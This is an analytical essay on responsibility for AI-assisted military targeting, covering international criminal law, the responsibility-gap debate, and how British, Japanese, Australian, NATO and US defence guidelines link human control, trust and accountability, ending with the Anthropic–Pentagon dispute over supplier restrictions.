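Kwik and van Engers conclude that a state arguably could not use a fully opaque weapon and still meet all its obligations. Their reasoning about the period before an attack is mostly about foresight. A commander who doesn't know how a system will react to crowds, decoys or jamming cannot form the expectations that proportionality and precautions depend on. But they accept that nobody can analyse an algorithm in the field, and that the commander needs only a reasonable understanding of how the weapon will behave there. At this stage, their argument therefore supports a demand for predictable systems more than a demand for explainable ones.

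They also write mainly about physical weapons, while Sullivan's argument covers software that selects targets for humans to approve, such as Israel's Gospel. Israeli officials credited Gospel with raising the number of targets found in Gaza from 50 a year to more than 100 a day. Sullivan argues that people who do not know the reasons behind such recommendations cannot assess them by the law's human standards of judgment.

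Defenders of opaque systems can reply that commanders have always relied on things they could not inspect. An officer who fires a guided missile seldom knows how its seeker works and relies on the weapons review. Boothby thinks commanders may do the same with AI the state has issued to them.

The comparison between an opaque AI system and a missile works when the system only guides the weapon. Someone else chose the target and can give a reason for it, and the seeker's hidden workings affect only whether the missile reaches it. A system that nominates the target is involved in the choice itself, for which the commander needs a reason.

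Intelligence reporting is a closer comparison. A commander may receive a report from an unnamed informant through an agency that won't reveal how it recruited the informant. Armies act on such reports, and the law permits it. NATO forces grade the source's reliability from A to F and the information's credibility from 1 to 6. A model's track record resembles a reliability grade, but credibility depends on what the report contains. If the informant reports that the truck took mortar rounds from a depot to a farm on Tuesday, an analyst can check Tuesday's drone footage. A model that gives only a label provides no such details to check.

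Someone at the agency has usually also met the informant and can question him again, or discover that he owes the driver money. The commander lacks this knowledge because of a division of labour in which somebody else has it, but nobody has the equivalent knowledge of an opaque model. A fault in a model can also recur at every headquarters that uses it, whereas an informant's grudge spoils a few reports.

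The reply still has some merit. Intelligence sometimes comes as a conclusion without reasons, and analysts can be mistaken about why they believed something. It would be inconsistent to let an anonymous tip count toward a targeting decision but exclude an unexplained label with a better record. A commander can reasonably treat the label like such a tip, as a reason to look at the truck and as support for other evidence. The label alone will rarely be enough to overcome the presumption that the driver is a civilian.

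### Who answers for one mistaken strike

Suppose the commander orders the strike, and the three men in the truck turn out to be unarmed farm workers. If a reasonable commander with the same information would have fired, the strike was a tragedy but probably not a violation. If a reasonable commander would have waited for another drone to pass over, what investigators must prove depends on whom they accuse.

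The commander who gave the order might face a charge of intentionally directing an attack against civilians, a war crime under the statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC). Article 30 of the statute generally requires intent and knowledge. He must have meant to carry out the attack, and must have either meant the consequence or been aware that it would occur in the ordinary course of events. ICC judges have read this awareness requirement as virtual certainty. If he honestly believed the men were fighters, he lacked the required knowledge, even if the belief was careless. The same applies to the operator who advised him.

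The court therefore cannot punish most careless strikes, whether or not a computer was involved. Opacity mainly affects the evidence. If the screen had shown that the label was based on an ambulance service's radio signals, approving the strike would suggest that the operator and the commander knew what they were attacking. Approval provides no such evidence when the screen shows only the label.

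Some courts have accepted less than virtual certainty. The Yugoslavia tribunal, for example, held that recklessness was enough for the crime of attacking civilians. Kwik and van Engers argue that even a standard based on awareness of risk will fail if the user "operates in complete obscurity". But a user who cannot explain any single output may still know how often the system has been right. In the earlier example, 95 of 293 alerts were true. If a commander knows this and orders strikes on ten unverified alerts, the chance that all ten vehicles are hostile is about 1 in 78,000, assuming the errors are independent. He cannot tell which strikes will hit harmless vehicles, but he can be practically certain that at least one will. Lawyers could still dispute whether he directed an attack against civilians, but he could hardly use the model's opacity as a defence.

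A learning system can also produce a harmful result that nobody asked for. Kwik and van Engers discuss *United States v. Coscia* (2017), in which a court found that a trader had intended to manipulate a market through software. The court relied heavily on testimony that he had asked for programs that would do this. The legal scholar Yavar Bathaee doubts that the conviction would have been possible without that testimony. If the trader had only told a learning program to maximise profit, it might have discovered the same strategy by itself. A targeting model trained to find enemy vehicles could likewise learn to flag farm trucks without anyone intending it.

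Proving causation can be difficult for similar reasons. If wind blows a missile into a block of flats, the person who fired it has still caused the damage, provided a reasonable person could have foreseen it. But if enemy camouflage confuses a model in a way nobody knew was possible, the commander can argue that the result was unforeseeable. That defence would be harder to use if people had understood the weakness beforehand.

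A superior who gave no order may still be liable through command responsibility. Under Article 28 of the ICC Statute, prosecutors must prove that the superior had effective control of the forces, knew or should have known that they were committing or about to commit crimes, and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish those crimes. The "should have known" standard seems to allow liability even when an AI system is opaque, since a general who ignores weekly reports of false alerts can hardly claim to have had no warning.

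However, a commander can be held responsible for what they should have known about only if it was a crime. If the people who carried out the strike lacked criminal intent, they committed no crime under the Rome Statute, and software cannot commit one. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026), which is mainly about cyber weapons, argues that command responsibility deepens the accountability problem, partly for this reason. It also points to the delay between authorising an autonomous system and the attack, which lets a commander disclaim knowledge of what the system did. National military law can cover more than the ICC does, because an officer can be disciplined for neglecting a duty without having intended to kill anyone.

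The developer is far from the strike but may know more about the model's faults than anyone else. The International Criminal Court (ICC) can try only individuals, so it cannot try the company. An engineer could be guilty of aiding a crime if someone else committed it and she helped for the purpose of facilitating it, but few engineers will have had that purpose. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Contemporary accomplices?* (2026) discusses this kind of liability. AI suppliers can be more closely involved in attacks than the makers of shells were. In SIPRI's *The military AI industry's involvement in armed conflict* (2026), Bruun and Bo note that suppliers may need to monitor and update their products during use, and that armed forces without enough technical knowledge may depend on their advice. If a supplier learns that its model flags farm trucks as targets and leaves the model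 unchanged, it can no longer say that the fault was unforeseeable.

Product liability might not require proof of fault, but Kwik and van Engers cite several writers who reject such strict liability for military use. In *Collaboration without over-reliance*, Bruun and Goussac (2026) support considering the law at the design stage, but warn that states may come to depend too heavily on companies to make systems lawful.

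The state is the easiest party to connect to the strike. Under the UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles, a state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches its obligations. Armed forces are organs of the state, so their conduct is attributable to it. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* stresses that this holds whoever or whatever carried out the action. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) agrees that attribution is easy to settle and argues that the real difficulty is individual responsibility.

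That is right about attribution, but the dead men's relatives would still have to prove a breach. They generally do not need to prove criminal intent, only that the forces failed to take some feasible precaution. The state has the logs and can argue that the mistake was reasonable. If the model is opaque, the relatives cannot show that the label rested on something absurd, and the state may not know whether it did. The relatives could still succeed by showing that nobody looked for other evidence.

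### The responsibility-gap argument

Philosophers have asked whether it would be fair to blame anyone in such a case, whatever the law allows. The usual starting point is Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He was a computer programmer as well as a philosopher, and he argued roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it. She must have known the relevant facts, and she must have been able to choose freely between alternatives in the light of them.
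2. With an ordinary machine, somebody usually has this control. The manual describes what the machine will do, so the operator answers for the results when it works as described, and the manufacturer answers when it does not.
3. A learning machine acts on what it has learned, and neither its operator nor its manufacturer can predict everything it will do.
4. Nobody, then, has enough control over some of its actions to be fairly held responsible for them.

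Matthias called these cases the responsibility gap. He thought society would keep using learning machines regardless, so the gap would grow. One of his examples is a robot dog that learns to save its battery by galloping, and then runs into a small child. The manufacturer did not program it to gallop, and the parents had no reason to expect it.

The dog learns while in use, whereas the truck model's weights stay fixed until the next release. Matthias's argument therefore applies to the model mainly because neural networks are opaque, a problem he also discusses. The truck case also differs in that a person approves the strike. Matthias considered having an expert verify each output when he discussed a program that diagnoses lung cancer where no senior pathologist is available. He objected that if every machine could have an expert beside it, nobody would need the machine. That objection is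 too strong for targeting, because checking a nominated truck takes less work than finding it among 10,000 vehicles. But having an expert check every target still puts pressure on any force that receives a hundred a day.

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) uses this problem to argue against autonomous weapons. He imagines an aircraft, controlled by an advanced AI, that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. His main premise is that a war can be fought justly only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He considers three candidates for that responsibility. The designers may have warned that the machine would make its own choices, in which case they are not responsible for what it chose. The commanding officer could neither predict nor control what it did. The machine cannot meaningfully be punished, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow rejects all three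 and concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

Sparrow's argument concerns machines that make their own decisions, so it does not directly cover the truck case, where a person decides. Matthias's argument relies on unpredictability. Its knowledge condition is the part that applies to decision support, because the operator does not know why the system classified the truck as hostile.

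### Replies to the argument

The most common reply is that a person can be responsible for a particular outcome without controlling it. A drunk driver who cannot control the car at the moment of the crash is still responsible, because he could have refused the drink. Similarly, an officer decides whether to send an unpredictable weapon into a village. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems do not necessarily create a responsibility gap. Schieman also grants that people who release lethal robots are, in an obvious sense, responsible for what the robots do.

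An attack near Bakhmut two years ago illustrates the reply. Castellanos-Jankiewicz reports that ten autonomous drones, using AI to identify targets, killed at least two combatants there. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said of the method, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". Someone who launches drones with that expectation may not know which individuals will die, but knows enough about the outcome to be held accountable for it.

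The reply is even stronger for decision support, because the operator knows that she doesn't know the basis of the label. People can often plead ignorance when they didn't realise they were missing something, but much less easily when they did realise and acted anyway, particularly as Article 50 requires them to resolve doubt in the civilian's favour. On this view, opacity gives her a reason to hold back rather than an excuse for going ahead. She could still be excused if her superiors had wrongly assured her that an alert was as good as a confirmed sighting, and the blame would then move to them.

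This leaves cases in which everyone was careful. For example, a model may have passed good tests and the commander may have looked for and found other evidence, but the system still failed because of an unusual shade of paint. In such cases, one can reject Sparrow's premise that a war is just only if somebody is responsible for each death. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* also argues that a responsibility gap is not necessarily a problem. Wars have always included accidental deaths for which nobody was to blame. Matthias describes a technician who loses a remotely controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm through no fault of his own, so society bears the loss. This reasoning is convincing for rare failures, but a force cannot keep calling failures accidents if they recur and it could reduce them by using a system it understands better.

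Others agree that someone must answer but deny that it has to be an individual. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", under which states would be liable for the harm done by autonomous weapons. This would help the farm workers' families, whether or not anyone had a guilty mind. It would not satisfy people who think a person should be punished for a wrongful killing.

*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects Sparrow's argument as incoherent. The objection is roughly that if the machine really decides for itself, it is odd to rule out holding it responsible, and if it only carries out what people built and ordered it to do, those people are responsible. Sparrow could answer that a machine may be too independent for its makers to control and still, like a dog, not be the kind of thing that deserves blame. His argument fits an image model even less well, since an image model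 decides nothing and has no purposes of its own.

The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* challenges the claim that there is no fitting subject of punishment. Its argument might matter for a future machine with interests of its own, but it doesn't help with the truck, because deleting a network's weights punishes nobody. Kwik and van Engers also point out that the law of war places obligations on humans, not on their tools.

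### Which gaps an explanation would close

Some of what people call a responsibility gap has little to do with black boxes. One way to test whether a gap comes from opacity is to imagine that investigators have a complete and true explanation of the output, and ask whether this would change who can answer for the harm. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a study of people working with swarms of machines, lists four gaps that this test can separate.

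The gap that opacity causes most directly is that the people involved cannot explain the reason for a decision to others. A true explanation would largely close this gap, because the officers could then tell the farm workers' families that the model had mistaken irrigation pipes for mortar tubes, and the developers could correct the fault.

A culpability gap, where nobody can legitimately be blamed, is different because blame depends on what people knew or could have found out before the strike. If engineers discover a year later that the model confuses pipes with mortars, that alone does not make the operator guilty. It could show that the developers overlooked something a competent tester would have found, and it would put everyone who used the model afterwards on notice.

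The study also describes an active responsibility gap, in which no one is sufficiently aware, capable or motivated to prevent the harm. Opacity contributes more to the lack of awareness than to the lack of motivation. People are less motivated when each assumes that somebody else is checking.

That assumption is easy to make when many people contribute. The study traces decisions through the system's concept, data, training, testing and use, and Khotcholava (2026) notes in *Industry responsibility in developing military AI* that companies make formative design choices long before deployment. A program of simple, readable rules could raise the same difficulty if fifty people had written it and each had made a small mistake. Some philosophers draw the opposite conclusion from the number of people involved, as in "No gap, but abundance", a paper cited by Wood and Rebera. An explanation might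 help identify which mistake mattered, but the organisation would still need to have decided who was in charge of what.

The last of the four is a public accountability gap, in which citizens get no explanation from public institutions. Secrecy is often enough to cause it. After the Barisha strike, Barakat would have had no answer even if the model had been perfectly transparent, because the people who could have examined it did not have to tell him anything.

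Missing records are another obstacle. When jamming cuts the link to a drone, Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes, no one can verify what the drone detected or targeted, even after the strike. Kwik and van Engers make a similar point about weapons destroyed on impact. In both cases, investigators have no output to explain.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz's main example, however, is largely one of weak enforcement. In July 2026 a Russian drone guided by experimental AI killed three civilians in Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia region. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station, and it flew without a link to them, failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering. Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks who intended those deaths, since the operators had chosen a category of target and not a victim. But people chose the petrol station, and they could say why. Investigators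 could examine whether it was a lawful target, and how much danger to civilians those people should have expected, without understanding how the drone steered. Bringing them to court would be harder. Matthias has also come to stress power as well as technology. In 2023 he told The Irish Times that nobody could close the gap without confronting the big technology firms and wealthy people "who can afford to ignore every rule".

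## How defence guidelines connect trust, control and responsibility

Defence ministries try to prevent responsibility gaps by deciding who will answer for an AI system before anyone uses it. Their official texts share the reasoning that people stay in control of the system, that this control makes them responsible for what it does, and that a system deserves trust if it is both reliable and under human control. The fullest statement of this reasoning is in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a directive usually known as JSP 936. It binds all the ministry's staff and covers uses as different as recognising objects in surveillance images and running personnel software.

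### The argument in JSP 936

The cover note bases British policy on "meaningful human control (and therefore human responsibility and accountability)". People exercise this control through what the UK Ministry of Defence calls context-appropriate human involvement, so how much they are involved, and when, depends on the system. A footnote requires human involvement throughout a system's life, which means the operator shares control with the engineers who choose the training data and the officials who limit where the system may operate.

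Paragraph 49 brings in trust. Trusting AI, the ministry explains, does not mean handing over all control to it, but building reliable systems that operate under meaningful human control. Put together, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People take part in developing, approving and using the system in ways that suit its context, and so exercise meaningful control over it.
2. Because they control it, they are responsible and accountable for what it does.
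3. Tests show that the system is reliable enough for its intended use.
4. A reliable system under meaningful human control deserves the trust of its operators, of allies and of the public.

Paragraphs 56 to 58 require the officials who govern a project to identify a responsible person for each factor that contributes to the result, such as the correctness of the training data. The officials must also state who is ultimately accountable for each agreed use of the system, and check again if the use changes. The UK Ministry of Defence adds that the operator is not solely responsible for how a system behaves. In the truck example, one official might answer for the training images, another for the test results, and the commander for ordering the strike.

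The cover note derives responsibility from control, whereas paragraph 56 derives it from humans' status as unique moral agents. The difference matters when control is weak. If responsibility depends on control, an operator who has ninety seconds and only a label to go on may not be responsible for a wrong strike, and the ministry would have to give her more time or information before it could hold her to account. If responsibility depends only on being a moral agent, some human is responsible however little control anyone had, so an official could declare that people remain responsible for any system.

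The cover note treats people as responsible because they have control. It would be unwise to read too much into its one "therefore", particularly as the UK Ministry of Defence discloses that AI helped to produce the cover page and foreword. The ministry's follow-up report on putting the directive into practice, *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), reasons in the opposite direction. It starts from the accountable person's legal obligations and uses them to determine how much human intervention is necessary.

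This need not be circular, because the law of war fixes some of the obligations independently. A commander has to verify a target whatever software he uses, so he needs enough control, time and information to do so. Read in this way, the British argument implies that officials can call control meaningful only if the particular operator and commander could have carried out their legal duties with what the system gave them. JSP 936 would be stronger if it stated this test.

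The argument that control and reliability justify trust works best for outsiders. If a member of Parliament asks why she should trust the targeting software, the ministry can tell her that it has passed its tests and that trained officers control it. The operator is one of those officers, so their control gives her no reason to trust the software. She has to depend on its reliability and on whatever she can find out about the truck.

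The UK Ministry of Defence also has two aims for trust. It favours processes that increase allies' trust in AI, since these help remove hesitancy and let decision-makers move faster (paragraph 109). It also calls for training that lets users calibrate their trust to different conditions, including unusual cases that strain both the human and the machine (paragraphs 129 and 130). These aims can conflict, because an operator with well-calibrated trust will sometimes hesitate for good reason.

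### How testing takes the place of explanation

Understanding, one of the five ethical principles in JSP 936, requires that the relevant people appropriately understand both AI systems and their outputs. In paragraph 60, the UK Ministry of Defence concedes that it can be difficult or impossible to explain an individual decision in terms that humans can follow. The ministry writes, "What matters is the effectiveness and performance of these systems," and so considers testing critical. It reasons that even when nobody can explain an individual operation, people can know the overall level of risk and judge from it whether the system is effective, safe and worth using.

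The reasoning in paragraph 60 suits some decisions well. An official choosing between two image-recognition models needs to know how often each one fails. A commander deciding about one truck needs more than an overall failure rate. In the earlier worked example, a system classified 98 per cent of vehicles correctly, but only 32 per cent of its alerts were true. Paragraph 60 gives no argument for treating overall performance as what matters in both decisions.

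Other paragraphs partly fill this gap. When a system advises an operator, paragraph 42 recommends that officials identify alternative sources of information and where they come from, to show how far the AI might influence the operator's decision. Officials should also weigh the risk of opaque and unpredictable behaviour against the option of using existing technology. For systems with major or greater risk, they should record their reasons and have them agreed at a suitable level.

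How far these measures help depends partly on whether they are compulsory. JSP 936 uses "must" for requirements and "should" for recommended practice. Officials must name responsible people, define where the system may operate, set performance targets and demonstrate that it meets them. They must also work out how much understanding each group of users needs. But JSP 936 only recommends the second source of information for the operator, explanations suited to different users and displays designed to be interpretable. The UK Ministry of Defence is therefore stricter about who answers for a system and how well it performs than about what would help an operator question a single result.

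Auditing the software afterwards also has limits. In ordinary software, engineers can trace a requirement, such as "distinguish trucks from tanks", to the code that carries it out. With machine learning, they often cannot trace it that far. The ministry acknowledges in paragraph 139 that this makes it difficult to ensure that the software meets its requirements. It responds by repeating that officials need to record why they chose AI over other approaches.

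The approval system also relies partly on human review. The organisation responsible for a project can approve it when the ethical risk is minor or moderate. Major risks go to a defence-wide committee, and severe or critical ones go to the ministry's second most senior civil servant or occasionally to ministers. AI that contributes to the use of force receives special attention. Ratings are based on residual risk, the risk that would remain if all the safeguards worked as intended. Human review of each alert could count as one of these safeguards. If officials assume that the review works, they may rate the targeting software's risk too low, because the reviewer has no good way of checking the label.

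### Japan's reviews

Japan relies less on general statements than on a series of reviews. The Ministry of Defense's 2025 *Guideline for Responsible AI Application in Research and Development* applies to defence equipment from the first concept to the end of development. Officials first ask whether the AI's output affects any destructive function of the system that contains it. If it does not, they class the project as low-risk, and the office running the project does its own assessment.

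Other projects go to a legal and policy review before work starts. Reviewers ask whether the project complies with international and domestic law (Requirement A-1) and whether it avoids creating a lethal weapon that operates completely without human involvement (A-2). The Ministry of Defense cancels projects that fail this review. Projects that pass count as high-risk and face technical reviews at milestones such as the start of the project, design approval, the start of testing and the start of operation.

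This gives Japanese reviewers specific points at which they can stop a project, which many statements of principle lack. However, the initial sorting can understate the risk of software that is not part of a weapon. Officials could class a program that labels vehicles on an analyst's screen as low-risk and leave the project office to assess it, although a commander may order a strike because of the label.

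Three of the technical review's seven requirements concern opacity and responsibility. Under B-1, "Clarification of Human Responsibility", reviewers ask whether the operator can intervene at the right time and to the right degree, and whether the project has clearly defined the operator's responsibility. Under B-2, they ask whether operators can become proficient in the system's behaviour and limits, and whether the design discourages excessive reliance. B-4 requires developers to make clear which data, methods and algorithms they used, so that others can verify them later, and to name who is accountable in the development organisation.

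Asking about the timing of control is sensible, because a button that cancels an attack doesn't help an operator who sees the alert too late. But B-1 treats responsibility mainly as something to define, and a project could define the operator's responsibility clearly while giving her no way to judge the label.

Although Japan's Ministry of Defense lists the opacity of AI's inference processes among the technology's risks, none of the seven requirements calls for an explanation of a single output. Such explanations come up only in an appendix, which lists example tools from a Pentagon toolkit. One of them, InterpretML, gives reasons for individual predictions. For B-2, the appendix suggests a nine-question test of how much people trust a system. Developers would have to compare the answers with the system's error rate to find out whether operators' trust is justified.

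### Naming the person who answers

Australia goes further than Britain or Japan in tying accountability to a particular post. The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2025), released in March 2026, gives each AI capability an Accountable Officer who answers for its actions, decisions and outcomes. The role passes to someone else as the capability moves between stages, such as from purchase into service, and officials must document each transfer. Accountable Officers remain accountable when they delegate tasks, and everyone else remains accountable for their own contribution.

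After a strike like the one on the farm workers, this would make it harder for one office to pass responsibility to another. But the department's examples of Accountable Officers are capability managers, capability sponsors and design authorities, who may be far from the attack and may never have seen the truck. Such an officer would hardly have the intent that a war-crimes court requires. Investigators would know whom to question, but they would still have to find out whether that person could have prevented the deaths.

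The Australian Department of Defence states that nobody can transfer accountability to a technology and that humans will always be accountable. In 2019, states discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty, adopted eleven guiding principles. One of them similarly calls for humans to retain responsibility "since accountability cannot be transferred to machines".

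That premise is hard to dispute, but it leaves open whether a human is accountable or nobody is. Matthias worried about the second possibility. To rule it out, the states would have had to add a claim about the humans, for example that they had enough control over the weapon or knowingly took the risk of using it. The Australian text omits the same step. A department can appoint someone to answer questions and face discipline, but the appointment alone does not make it fair to blame that person for what an opaque system did.

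### "Explainable" as another word for traceable

Australia includes "explainable" among its principles. Its Department of Defence defines this as a requirement that the "function and relationship between inputs and outputs" be traceable, and that people be able to interact meaningfully with the technology. If the department wants records, a log of which image went in and which label came out would be enough, and nobody would need to know why the model produced that label. If it wants officials to be able to follow the route from image to label, most neural networks would fail, and Australia would have to do without much of the AI it plans to use. The department presumably means something closer to record-keeping.

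The principles that NATO allies adopted in 2021 make a similar combination. Under the heading "explainability and traceability", they call for AI applications to be appropriately understandable and transparent, including through review methods, sources and procedures. The UK Ministry of Defence says its own principles are closely aligned with NATO's. When the ministry issued JSP 936, a NATO review board was still developing a standard for certifying responsible AI.

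Under the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles, AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The principles do not mention explanation by name. "Traceable" means that relevant personnel have an appropriate understanding of the technology and that its methods, data sources and documents can be audited. "Governable" includes the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

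Many of these ideas reappear in the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. The declaration is not legally binding, and 58 states had endorsed it by December 2024, according to Japan's Ministry of Defense. These states commit to making development methods, data sources and documentation transparent to the relevant defence personnel and open to audit by them, and to training users well enough to make informed judgments and reduce the risk of automation bias.

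Auditable records help investigators more than operators. A ministry that counts them as explainability can comply with its own principle even if its operators cannot say why the system is showing them a truck.

### Judgment instead of control

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American weapons policy does not use the British phrase "meaningful human control". In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the original 2012 directive, describes the January 2023 version as its first major update.

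Judgment can demand less than control. A commander uses judgment in deciding when and where to launch a weapon, even if nobody can steer it afterwards. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires judgment, so a human does not have to approve each attack. An article in Lawfare explains that the directive determines which weapons need an additional senior review, and does not ban or allow any particular type. A former official whose office rewrote the directive complains in War on the Rocks that many people in the Pentagon wrongly believed it prohibited autonomous weapons, while campaigners suspected the department of stockpiling them.

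The Pentagon has never formally defined "appropriate levels". Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, reports that American diplomats defended the vagueness in 2016, arguing that the right level depends on where the weapon operates. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the updated directive because its key terms are ambiguous. Some flexibility is reasonable, since a missile that defends a ship against other missiles leaves less time for thought than a drone over a village. But it is difficult to show that a weapon has failed the requirement if nobody says what would count as too little judgment.

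Tan gives an example of how the uncertainty affects responsibility. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a formation of tanks that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover, and it is unclear whether the swarm may now hunt for them one by one. If it then breaks the law of war, Tan argues, it is also unclear whether or how the commander who approved the original target would be responsible. The difficulty would remain even if engineers could explain everything the drones did, because it concerns what the commander authorised. Still, a commander who launches a swarm at tanks can expect them to move, so he could not easily claim that the search surprised him.

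The directive covers weapons, so software that only labels the truck for a human may fall outside it. The 2020 principles apply more widely. Pentagon official Michael Horowitz, who co-authored the aircraft experiments described earlier, told Breaking Defense that the 2023 directive requires autonomous weapons that use AI to follow the department's AI guidelines, like any other AI system. Tan thinks the line between weapons and other software will become harder to maintain as AI agents plan operations and propose courses of action, and notes that in the Iran war AI already contributed to steps before and after weapons were fired.

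It is also hard to tell how often the senior review has mattered. A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. Breaking Defense concluded that either no proposed weapon had met the criteria or those that did had received waivers. The deputy secretary of defence can waive most of the review when the military need is urgent, which is also when commanders are most likely to want a weapon that testers have not finished testing.

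### The texts side by side

| Text | Who is responsible | What operators should understand | Explanation of single outputs | Human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, JSP 936 (2024) | A named person for each contributing factor, and someone ultimately accountable for each use | Behaviour, performance and limits, so that they can calibrate trust | May be impossible; testing takes its place | Meaningful human control through involvement suited to the context |
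| Japan, guideline (2025) | The operator, as the project defines her responsibility; an accountable person in the development organisation | Behaviour, performance range and operation | Only in an example tool in the appendix | Operator control at a suitable time and to a suitable degree |
| NATO, principles (2021) | Humans, with no particular post named | AI should be appropriately understandable | No separate requirement | Suitable human-machine interaction; ability to switch the system off |
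| United States, ethical principles (2020) | Personnel who develop, deploy and use AI | The technology and its methods, to an appropriate degree | No separate requirement | Ability to switch the system off |
| United States, Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Those who authorise, direct or operate the weapon | Its capabilities and limits | No separate requirement | Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force |
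| Australia, policy settings (2026) | An Accountable Officer, and all officials for their own contributions | Enough to use it, through training that matches the risk | A traceable relationship between inputs and outputs | A control model that the Accountable Officer ensures is appropriate |
| Political Declaration (2023) | A responsible human chain of command, with senior officials overseeing the gravest uses | Capabilities and limits, and the risk of automation bias | No; development must be open to audit | Safeguards such as switching the system off |
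| UN guiding principles (2019) | Humans, within a responsible chain of command | Not specified | No | Human-machine interaction that depends on the context |

None of these texts bars a system merely because nobody can explain its individual outputs. Most of them call for operators to have some knowledge of what the system can do and where it fails, but this general knowledge would not help an operator decide whether a particular label is wrong.

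They also differ in what "control" has to achieve. Being able to switch off a drone that has begun to attack the wrong vehicles is a safeguard if someone can see it happening and the link still works. An off switch adds little to decision support, because the operator can always ignore the label, and switching off the software would not tell her whether the truck is hostile.

### What stands in December 2026

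The UN talks have not turned the 2019 principles into binding rules. In 2023 the UN's New Agenda for Peace set 2026 as the target for a treaty prohibiting fully autonomous weapons. The 128 states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva in November 2026. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reports that they could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a legally binding ban. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from the United States and Russia. The states agreed to keep talking but left open whether any future measures would be legally binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

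The failure leaves existing law in place, including the duties to verify targets and take precautions. States still lack a shared, binding statement of how much human control an autonomous weapon needs. Even a treaty on autonomous weapons might have left out decision-support systems such as the one in the truck example.

In the United States, Directive 3000.09 was still in force in July 2026, but under review. Tan describes a White House memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update it. That period ended by late October at the latest, so the 2023 wording is best treated as provisional. The political pressure has been to adopt AI faster, and Weaver (2026) reported in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* that on 8 June President Trump directed the armed forces and national security agencies to do so.

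Britain is also reconsidering its policy. In December 2025, officials told the UK Ministry of Defence's outside ethics advisers that the ministry's approach to AI needed refreshing, partly because the technology had advanced so far since 2022. The ministry's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) record that the officials intended to reaffirm the ethical principles.

### Who answers for reliability: Anthropic and the Pentagon

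The official texts assign responsibility mostly within the armed forces and the ministries that run them. The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, Claude's developer, raised the question of what role suppliers should have. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

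The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one, and on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The majority accepted the government's argument that the company's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August, a California court had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026).

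Retained human responsibility supports part of the Pentagon's case. If officers have to answer for an attack, they have a good claim to decide which lawful tools to use in it. A supplier that could alter or withdraw a model during a war would have control over operations without answering for them. Altering the model could also undermine the testing, since officers would no longer be using the version the testers had approved.

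But control and reliability are separate steps in the argument for trust, and winning the dispute over control does not make a model more reliable. The officers who answer for the model depend heavily on what its developers know about its failures. A supplier's warning that its model is not ready for a certain use is evidence, whether or not the supplier should be able to forbid that use. A ministry may have better evidence and go ahead, but if the model then fails as the supplier warned, officials could hardly call the failure unforeseeable. The litigation has been about whether the designations were lawful, and the courts have not decided whether Claude is reliable enough for weapons or who would answer if it failed.

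JSP 936 presents safe AI as a joint effort by the ministry and its suppliers, who may disagree about which of them makes the final decision. British officials must satisfy themselves that AI developed abroad meets British policy, which requires the supplier's cooperation, especially if the model is secret as well as complex. Tan expects the Anthropic dispute to bring more public argument over such terms and wants the Pentagon, its contractors and outside experts to agree on clearer definitions.

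### How Britain has put its policy into practice

*Laying the Groundwork* gives the UK Ministry of Defence's own account of the first year under JSP 936. Seventeen organisations, from the Army to the body that builds nuclear warheads, have each appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer. These officers submit annual statements on whether their organisations follow the policy, and back them with auditable evidence. The ministry describes implementation as at a formative stage.

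The senior officers make sure that rules, training and routes for raising concerns exist. They do not develop, test or certify systems, and the ministry calls the role "strategic and facilitative, not operational or technical". In the truck example, such an officer could report that a project had a testing process and a named risk owner. The technical staff would determine whether the model confuses farm trucks with military ones.

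In their statements, all the officers said the most significant challenge was a shortage of suitably qualified and experienced staff. Over half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, but the ministry was still working out how to turn its general policy into guidance for particular uses. It also warned that organisations might duplicate work if they were not mature enough to judge what suppliers were selling them.

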